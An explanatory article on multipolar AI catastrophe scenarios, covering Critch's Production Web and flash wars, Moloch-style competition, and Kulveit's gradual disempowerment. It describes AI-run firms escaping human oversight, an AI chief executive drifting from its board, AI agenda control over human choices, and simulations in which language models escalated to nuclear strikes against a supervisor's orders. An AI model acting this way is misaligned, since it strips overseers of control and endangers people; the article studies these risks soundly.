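# Catastrophic and dystopian AI futures without a single dominant agent

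## What a catastrophe without a dominant AI would be

Advanced artificial intelligence could ruin humanity's future even if no single AI, government or group ruled the world. Rival powers might compete until they destroyed each other or the conditions people need to live. People might gradually hand work, government and culture over to AI until they no longer had any influence over them. They might also be entertained and looked after, but no longer needed for anything. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a takeover in which one system or its owners seize control of everything.

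Catastrophic and dystopian futures without a dominant AI are harder to follow than a takeover story because they have no culprit with a plan. People who discuss them also often misunderstand each other because they use the same few words in different senses.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a "world order in which there is a single decision-making agency at the highest ...". Such an agency could fend off every threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine so powerful that nobody could thwart it. Bostrom borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member.

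The concept of a singleton is broader than "world government". Bostrom also counted a world in which all advanced cultures converge on the same values, and one in which a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone, because in either case the world would act as one agent. A singleton could still contain a great variety of people and organisations with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that no participant wants.

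A world with a singleton is unipolar, as it would be if one company's AI could overrule every army and government. A multipolar world has several major powers, human or AI, and none of them dominates. This would be the case if the United States, China and a dozen firms each ran AIs of about equal strength.

This use of "multipolar" goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed human intelligence. *Superintelligence 17* (Grace, 2015), from Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, summarises its multipolar scenario as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world". Such a world might arise by itself, or people might create it deliberately for safety. Forecasting it takes knowledge that forecasting a singleton does not, because the outcome depends on how the agents interact as well as on what each of them wants. One case in the book assumes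 cheap machine substitutes for human workers, light regulation and strong property rights. Even if nobody wishes the workers ill, wages then fall to roughly the price of the machines, possibly below what a human needs to survive, while the owners of capital collect all the income.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) separates the two kinds of world by whether any agent gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In its multipolar scenario, progress stalls before any agent gains that lead, perhaps because treaties hold it back, but a singleton may still form later if the balance of power shifts. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a more durable arrangement, in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance long after they have transformed the world.

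Whether the world has a singleton is a separate question from how widely power is shared. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that many human wills can jointly direct a singleton, so a person can oppose capture of the future by a small group and still favour a singleton. Humans could also lose control to many AIs that hold each other in check. Bostrom compared this to the fate of the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. Modern humans were numerous and competed among themselves, but this did little for the long-term prospects of the others. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, allowed for the same possibility by asking whether power-seeking by AI systems would "in aggregate" disempower nearly all of humanity, which could happen without any one system becoming dominant.

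The term "intent-aligned" also helps distinguish these futures from a takeover. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. A trading program that faithfully pursues its owner's profit is intent-aligned, even if its trades help to crash a market. Bostrom's 2017 paper separates the "control problem", how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the "political problem", how to make sure the people and institutions empowered by such AI use it for the common good. Intent alignment would solve much of the control problem, though an AI can try to do what its designers intend and still fail. It would not solve the political problem, so a world full of intent-aligned AIs could in principle still go badly.

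### How the idea developed

People worried about bad futures without a ruler before today's AI systems existed. Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" dates to 2004, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A year later he cited it for the possibility that evolutionary pressures lead to "radically dystopian outcomes" unless somebody coordinates against them. His *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and gave multipolar outcomes comparatively little room. Grace doubted that this reflected a wider consensus, and named the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published "What Failure Looks Like" in 2019. Andrew Critch posted "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes" on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021,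 according to the site's *Multipolar Scenarios* index page. In a summary circulated by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, he described robust agent-agnostic processes as those, such as wars and economies, that run on much the same whichever agents carry out the steps. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors published "Gradual Disempowerment", whose title is now the usual name for the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

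### The futures side by side

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks by whether anyone intends the harm and whether humans, AIs or both cause it. It also compares them by whether the harm comes from one agent or from interactions in which nobody can trace it to a single one, and whether it follows a straight causal line or runs through feedback loops. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Leading AI companies typically base their capability tests on the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not on the gradual kind.

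Questions like these show how the futures without a ruler differ from a takeover and from each other. The speeds are rough guesses because nobody has observed any of these futures.

| Future | Who acts | How fast | Does anyone intend the harm? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous competition | Many states, firms and AIs, none able to restrain the rest | Days for a war, decades for a slow contest over resources | Rivals may mean to hurt each other; nobody wants the total result | Extinction or collapse, or survival without influence if machines crowd people out |
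| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, governments and consumers who replace people with AI for ordinary reasons | Years to decades | No | Survival without influence; possibly extinction later |
| Contentment without a role | People who choose comfort, and the firms and AIs that supply it | Perhaps a generation or more | No; the suppliers aim to please | Survival in comfort, without influence |
| Takeover, for contrast | One AI, or a small group that controls AI | Days to years | Someone or something seeks power; the harm may be a by-product | Extinction, or survival under a ruler |

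The takeover row covers two dangers that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists separately. In one, a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human ones, overpowers humanity. In the other, the people who control a superintelligent AI use it to take over.

For most of the other rows, the answer on intent is "no". Chin's discussion of feedback helps explain how a catastrophe can happen without intent, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on each other, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as designed. For instance, a minor disruption in a highly optimised global supply chain might set off a cascade far larger than the original fault, and anyone looking only for a malicious agent or a defective machine would miss it.

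The scenarios in these rows can overlap or lead to one another. Competition can drive disempowerment, because a government that fears losing to a rival has an obvious reason to replace its officials with AI. A multipolar contest can also end with a winner who becomes a singleton. Gradual disempowerment and contentment without a role overlap too, but in the first people's choices stop shaping what happens, while in the second people are no longer needed. A well-fed and well-entertained population might even keep the vote for a while but have no use for it.

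### Extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. Carlsmith uses a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Catastrophic" is broader. Chin applies it to harms on the order of several million deaths, or to severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risks as a subset. A dystopia is a society in which people survive but live badly, or live without much of what makes a life worth having, such as a police state whose citizens can neither speak freely nor leave. A dystopia that fell after fifty years would be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it prevented most of the good that could have come after it.

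*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential outcomes into three endpoints and applies a separate standard of proof to each.

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive, so an event that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live all over the world and differ in how much they rely on modern infrastructure. Anyone arguing that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors as well as what would destroy their institutions.

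In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people survive but lose the organisation, technology and institutions they need for a viable future, and cannot regain them. Societies could stay poor and fragmented for centuries and still recover, and they could do so without recreating today's institutions.

Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This can happen even if the population is large, healthy and rich.

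These endpoints can overlap, and none of them implies the others. Sienicki and Sienicki also do some simple bookkeeping with probabilities that bears directly on futures without a dominant AI. Existential outcomes can arrive through a civilisation-scale catastrophe or without one, so the total risk is a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome with no such catastrophe)

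Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints once the catastrophe has struck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and that Q is 80 per cent. The chance of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people lose their influence for good through quiet institutional change, the total is 5 per cent, and an analyst who studied only wars, plagues and attacks would miss more than half of it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the chance of this quiet loss or claim that it is large, but they argue that anyone who leaves it out of the total must openly assume that it is zero.

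### Why comfort is not enough, and what "permanent" requires

A prosperous society can count as an existential catastrophe because the definition compares the future that humanity gets with the futures it could have had. Deaths are a poor measure of that gap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe with an enormous death toll might leave the survivors a workable route to recovery, while a population that lost nobody might have no route back to influence. People in that second position would depend on arrangements that they could not revise, even if their comfort later failed or they came to want some other kind of life.

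Loss of influence curtails humanity's potential only if the futures it closes off were much better than the one people are left with. That is partly a value judgement, on which people disagree. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the classification depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Carlsmith also treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate claims. His fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and his sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

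The word "permanent" is the more demanding part. People delegate to doctors, central banks and autopilots, and they can keep meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every component. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the test is whether people can still use their institutions to set the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Suppose a country lets an AI run its power grid. If it keeps engineers who could take over, it has merely delegated the work. If the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, the country has become dependent, which is riskier, but it could still train new ones. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains, and parliaments may keep passing laws after that point with no effect.

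Neither a long period without influence nor a slow recovery from collapse therefore proves that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is has to explain what prevents recovery. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely. A multipolar world has nobody in that position, and Bostrom listed several remedies that it has and a singleton lacks. When one state adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of a more flourishing society may inspire reform.

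All of those remedies rely on some other society that has not gone wrong in the same way. They would do little against a pressure that affected every state and firm at once and left any that resisted worse off. The argument about competition depends on whether AI would create such a pressure.

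## The case that competition alone can end in catastrophe

If firms and states could get ahead by replacing their own people with AI, and those that kept people fell behind, competition would push all of them to remove people. Critch (2021) argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that such a contest could end in human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

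Critch's argument rests on robust agent-agnostic processes, such as a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the path, and that person can change along the way. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's. Critch suspects that the same holds for some dangers from AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company may not stop a harmful process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

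Such processes can also be good. Critch gives the example of organisations with very few accidents, whose routines keep working when the staff change.

### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story about companies that automate themselves. It starts with an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies build it into "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their teams directly. The software spreads through nearly every industry because firms that leave most decisions to people begin to fall behind.

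The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a small economy. Critch calls this a production web, and it can run without input from outside companies. One member then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

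For a while people do very well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But its companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to follow. Each company's goal appears to be roughly to maximise production, but its real objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that was trained for good business results and that nobody can interpret. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only placating it. The courts are little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

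By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the web's business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then follow or lose significance. Governments that want to shut the web down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

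The fastest version replaces the companies with decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that hold money and make contracts through code. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They win the public over with free houses, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks, and eventually no humans are left. Critch explains this by arguing that robust processes probably contain a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects room temperature. Here, the mechanism is competitive pressure. If a firm keeps its human managers, it loses business to faster rivals, and the share of the economy under human management falls again. Critch warns against treating the pressure itself as an agent. Identifying the loop lets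 people predict the general result without knowing which firm or profession will be automated first, and helps them see where to intervene.

Critch describes the cause of the disaster in two compatible ways. First, many agents each contributed to it, which suggests giving every AI a strong preference against pushing humans aside. Second, pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control, which suggests reducing that pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He wants both remedies, though he concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

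The story does not fully explain why boards would let this happen to their own companies. In the discussion after the post, Critch described an AI chief executive that follows its board's instructions. At first the board meets with it regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will drift further from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Paul Christiano objected that an AI that drifts like this is misaligned, which would make the disaster a failure of alignment more than of competition.

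In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would keep loosening control over their technology until humans died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. These estimates are personal judgements, and the stories behind them illustrate a mechanism without providing data on how strong it is.

### A game between two firms

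A small game shows how a bad result can come from the situation rather than the players. Two firms are developing the same kind of AI product, and each can be cautious or cut corners on safety. Each cell lists Firm A's earnings first, then Firm B's.

| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B is cautious, Firm A earns 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being cautious. If Firm B cuts corners, Firm A earns 2 by doing the same and only 1 by being cautious. Firm A therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. Both cut corners and earn 2 each, although both could have earned 3 by being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a simple case of a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for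 everyone than another they could have reached.

Replacing either firm with another that faces the same payoffs would not change the outcome. A replacement that valued safety for its own sake might still be cautious, but it would earn 1 while its rival earned 4. In a real market, it would risk losing investors and customers until the rival took its place. A firm that pauses or pledges restraint while its rivals do not faces the same risk.

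Suppose instead that a regulator fines any firm 2 for cutting corners. Against a cautious rival, cutting corners now earns 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 for caution. Against a rival that cuts corners, it earns 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 for caution. Caution is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both firms are cautious, both earn 3, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, because without a fine, cutting corners earns a firm 1 more than caution in either case.

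The fine works only if it applies to both firms. If only Firm A's government imposes it, Firm A becomes cautious, Firm B keeps cutting corners, and Firm A's earnings fall from 2 to 1. Firm A's government then has a reason to drop the fine, much as countries relax their rules in the version of the Production Web where banks adapt.

Firms can also escape the trap without a regulator if they face each other repeatedly. Each could promise to be cautious for as long as the other is, and to cut corners forever after a single breach. A firm that breaks the deal gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping the deal is worthwhile if the firm values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But the threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and if a breach does not cause a disaster that ends the game.

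### Moloch, the ascended economy and joyless minds

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described this kind of trap in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for whatever makes civilisation cruel. Alexander applied it to competitions in which people can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others must copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects the essay with a paper by El and Zou, whose experiments put competing AI agents under a similar pressure.

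One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats that make art while food is plentiful. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to search for food loses slightly fewer of its young. After many generations of this selection, no rat makes art, even if none of them wanted that outcome.

Alexander named four things that keep such contests in check today. There are often resources to spare, and human bodies can only be pushed so hard. Firms and politicians usually have to please customers, workers and voters in order to win. People can also coordinate, through governments or social norms. He thought technology would weaken all four. A coffee plantation, for instance, has to offer conditions its pickers will accept, but it loses that reason to treat people well once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. As a remedy, he hoped for a single superintelligence that shared human values and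 could suppress every competitor. That would be a singleton, so readers who fear concentrated power may find it as worrying as the competition it is meant to stop.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish might change the conclusion. In the two-firm game, if the rival is the only other party that matters, a firm chooses caution only if it values the rival's earnings at least half as much as its own, so 5 per cent is far too little. A small concern for others could be enough if cutting corners endangered millions of bystanders, because the firm's small concern for each of them would add up. Even then, a firm that acted on its concern would have to survive the loss of income.

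Alexander applied the idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries help a parent drive a child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and each change increases profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, and even spread into space, while serving no human purpose.

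The simplest such economy has only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they could keep trading with each other even if no one else wanted either product.

Alexander raised serious objections to his own scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop that serves no one. Even if each company is owned by another, the chain of ownership should still end with human shareholders. He could see people dropping out only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer and each layer slightly distorted the demand it passed on. He also did not expect this future because he thought superintelligence would arrive too abruptly for anyone to build an economy around it. *Ascended Economy?* therefore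 describes how an economy might stop serving any purpose, but gives only weak reasons to expect that it will.

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" had already extended the argument from companies to minds. It describes a future in which minds can be copied and altered, so the most productive kinds multiply fastest. Humour, love, play and art survived in human evolution partly because they helped people attract mates and allies. If other minds could prove their abilities with less effort, these pleasures would become a competitive disadvantage, and minds that did nothing but work would crowd out those that enjoyed anything. In a bleaker version, the winners are assemblies of specialised modules with no conscious experience, which would leave a technically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit.

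Joseph Carlsmith returned to the problem in his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", where he asked whether values that include more than winning can compete over the long run with values concerned only with winning.

### Do firms have to be efficient?

All these arguments depend on those who hold back losing out to competitors, which often happens slowly in practice. A forum review of Critch's post praised it highly but found this weakness in almost all of its scenarios. They assume that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could account for most of these factors.

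The objection weakens some parts of the argument more than others. The Production Web scenario could happen even if some firms never automated, as long as those that did grew faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated firms start with 5 per cent of the economy and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 3 per cent. The automated firms would make up half the economy after about 45 years. If the automated firms grew by only 4 per cent a year, it would take about 300 years. By narrowing the gap in growth rates, inefficiency and customer loyalty can therefore make the shift take centuries instead of decades, leaving much more time to change course.

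Some obstacles would stop the process altogether. If every major economy reserved certain decisions for people by law, firms would gain no advantage from automating them, just as the fine removes the advantage in the two-firm game. The last step of the story also requires governments to fail to protect the land, water and air that their own officials need to stay alive. Critch's explanation is that they would act too late, after the companies had become indispensable. This is possible, but faster or cheaper production does not make it inevitable.

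### Flash wars and military AI

The argument is stronger for competition between armed states, because a state that falls behind may fear for its survival. In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. In the other, people watch the screens, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

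Critch says better detection would make this less likely, but he does not think it would be enough, because a false alarm would not be so deadly if each side were not deterring the other by threatening annihilation. He borrows the term "structural risk" from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for a danger that comes from the relationship between the parties. Here, the parties deeply distrust each other and have no agreed way to calm a crisis.

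Suppose, for illustration, that each country's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of raising a false alarm that starts a war. Over fifty years, two such systems have about a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Making the systems ten times more reliable reduces this to about 1 per cent, but if ten countries install the improved systems, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. Removing the standing order to retaliate would prevent wars of this kind whatever the error rate.

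A false alarm in September 1983 suggests that it can matter who carries out a step in a process. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount how the computers of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, reported five American missiles on their way. Procedure required him to notify his superiors, who might have launched a counterattack, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. An officer or program that followed the rules might have passed the warning on, so the process was less agent-agnostic than it looked only because Petrov disobeyed them.

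Fujimoto and Benz argue that an arms race would steadily remove people like Petrov. Commanders who compare human operators with AI will find the AI faster, possibly cheaper and free of human limitations, and refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more functions, operations become too complex and opaque for anyone to supervise meaningfully. Fear of defeat drives armed forces to adopt AI, much as fear of bankruptcy drives companies in the Production Web. As evidence that this has begun, Fujimoto and Benz cite partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and an American command programme that uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and whose plans include nuclear command and control. These examples show armed forces bringing AI into their decisions, but still well short of handing the decisions over.

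The software that replaces an operator may also be quicker to escalate. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced many of these models with far more capable ones, and a simulated war has no real victims, so the results are a poor guide to what a military system would do today. They are still a reason to test such systems before anyone relies on them in a crisis.

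States could in principle agree to keep people in charge of their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might even insist that its adversaries do the same, because a fully autonomous arsenal would be more dangerous to everyone. Like the promise between the two firms, such a deal works only if each side can see what the other does. When a treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside, nuclear inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test can show whether an AI will escalate a war, or whether its human operator has any real say in what it does.

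Fujimoto and Benz also report the case against arms control. Inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy. Some scholars think agreements can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, and others think treaties cannot change conflicting interests. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons. Military AI has that problem too, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

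## The case that people lose power step by step

People could lose control of their societies even if most of them were growing richer and no AI disobeyed an order. The fullest statement of this view is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. In Critch's scenario, companies push people aside to stay ahead of their rivals. Kulveit and his co-authors examine what people then lose at work, in politics and in culture. In *Position*, the version they published at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, they conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", which would make it an existential catastrophe.

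### Six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems drift away from what people want.
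4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. When one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to follow, because wealth can buy political influence and political power can create wealth.
6. If this continues in all of them, people permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and in the extreme case they cannot survive.

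Societies also produce wars and pollution, so the opening claim may seem too generous to them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem for people choosing a career, defends the claim on the grounds that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived over the long run.

The argument depends most on the claim that people's influence weakens when AI does the work. People would still have votes and money after losing their jobs, so the argument needs a reason why these would stop giving them influence. If a good constitution were enough to keep a government honest, a whole population could retire and still govern itself. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that failure spreads, because otherwise voters could fix whatever went wrong in the economy. It could hold without the claim about harmful rewards, which mainly implies that people would lose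 power faster.

The argument also assumes that AI will become cheaper or better than people at nearly everything, including management and persuasion. If AI could never do some large, essential part of the work, the people who did it would keep their bargaining power.

### Control that comes from being needed

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to change what a system does, for example by voting, striking, suing, protesting or buying elsewhere. Implicit control comes from being needed, and requires no deliberate action. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep them healthy if he lives off taxes on their work, and a reason not to give orders his soldiers would refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people overlook implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

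Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A dockers' strike is a deliberate choice, but it hurts the port only if the port needs the dockers. The strike closes the port if they unload every ship, but if machines unload all but one ship in twenty, the port loses only 5 per cent of its traffic and can wait for the dockers to give up.

AI could similarly weaken a government's financial reason to invest in its citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's income is 1,000, of which 600 is wages, and that the government taxes wages at 30 per cent. A health programme costs 8 and makes workers productive enough to raise wages by 5 per cent. Wages rise by 30 and tax revenue by 9, so the programme pays for itself. If AI does most of the work and wages are only 60, the same programme raises wages by 3 and tax revenue by 0.9. A government that cared about its citizens, or feared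 losing an election, might still fund the programme, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

Votes are the hardest case for the argument, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and his co-authors must add that somebody has to respect the result. Governments do so partly because they depend on people who could otherwise stop paying taxes, running offices and serving in the army. How much democracy depends on this is a historical question that the six claims do not settle.

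People can also keep the vote but lose much of their influence over the outcome. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon modeled how AI could erode human agency. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways this could happen. Institutions can automate people out of a decision, or AIs can in effect become members of the group that decides. In the third, which he calls agenda control, people make the choice but an AI selects the options they see. This is the hardest to notice. Suppose a city council votes on three housing plans that an AI picked from forty. Even if the vote is free and counted honestly, the plan that most councillors would have preferred may be among the thirty-seven they never saw.

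### The economy

Companies have needed people as workers and as customers. People earned wages, and how they spent them steered what companies produced. Rich customers have always had more influence than poor ones, but a company that made nothing anybody wanted usually failed.

Competition gives companies an incentive to replace people, and the same pressure drives Critch's scenarios. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer company whose head knows the workers' families and does not want to dismiss anyone, but must do so or lose the business to a rival with cheaper robots.

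At first, losing power this way feels like success. 80,000 Hours describes financial firms whose AI trading systems beat human traders, so competitors buy the same systems. The loss of control shows later, when a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has all its legal powers, but it can no longer use them against the AI without harming the company.

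Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose that people's combined income triples from 100 to 300 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 10,000. Their share of the economy falls to 3 per cent, and most investment serves whoever controls the other 97 per cent. Many people would be happy with this outcome.

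A relative loss can become an absolute one even if nobody takes people's money away. People need land, energy and water, and so do data centres and automated factories. If competition for these resources raises the price of food and housing tenfold, someone whose income has tripled can buy only 30 per cent as much food and housing as before. Chin describes a more direct route, in which AI displaces people from paid work and they cannot afford to live. Whether either happens depends partly on who owns the machines and on what governments do with the proceeds.

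### Culture

Until recently, people had to create every story, song and sermon and pass it on to other people. An idea that ruined its believers therefore tended to lose the people who could spread it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, could grow only by converting or adopting outsiders, and they have almost died out. This safeguard was weak, and many destructive ideologies spread for decades despite it.

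AI removes part of the safeguard, because it can produce and spread ideas without people to carry them. Media companies have an ordinary commercial reason to use it, since AI can make entertainment cheaply and tailor it to each viewer, and they earn more when people keep watching. 80,000 Hours suggests that they might use AI to produce increasingly addictive material, which could gradually change what people want. Techniques developed for entertainment could then be used for political persuasion, which would weaken democratic control as well.

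In relative disempowerment, people might have better films, music and conversation than ever, but most new styles and ideas would start among AIs, and people would choose from whatever reached them. In absolute disempowerment, people might adopt beliefs that harm them and be unable to recognise the harm. They might also be unable to organise, because each had received a different account of events.

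A relative loss of power is harder to recognise in culture than in the economy, because most people have always had little say over their culture. Priests, publishers and film studios did far more to shape it. But the people in these roles were human, had children growing up in the same society, and usually had to hold a human audience. A culture that AIs largely wrote for one another would lack these limits. If AIs went on competing for human attention, they would still need a human audience, though attention is a poor guide to what is good for people.

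### The state

Kulveit told CBS News that "the states need citizens" because they pay taxes and fight in the army. They also staff government offices and enforce laws. The August 1991 coup against Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might not refuse, so whoever commanded them would have one less reason to worry about what the public would accept. Kulveit expects states that do not need their citizens to be less democratic, and compares them to today's oil states.

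Governments would have strong reasons to automate. AI could make public services faster and cheaper, and a country that kept slow human commanders might lose a war to one that used AI commanders. Politicians could use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters satisfied. 80,000 Hours suggests that officials might eventually not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them.

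If citizens lost influence only in the relative sense, their state might look admirable. The hospitals would be excellent, elections would be on time, and the winners would adopt whatever budget the AI recommended because nobody could improve on it. In absolute disempowerment, the state could take away people's freedoms or cut off their income, and they would have nothing to withhold in return. The same institutions could produce either result, so living well would not show that people were safe.

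### Why the three may fail together

When the economy, culture or the state has served people badly, they have often used the other two to correct it. In nineteenth-century Britain, campaigners turned public opinion against child labour in factories, and Parliament restricted it. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that this would work against AI, because AI would weaken human influence over all three at once.

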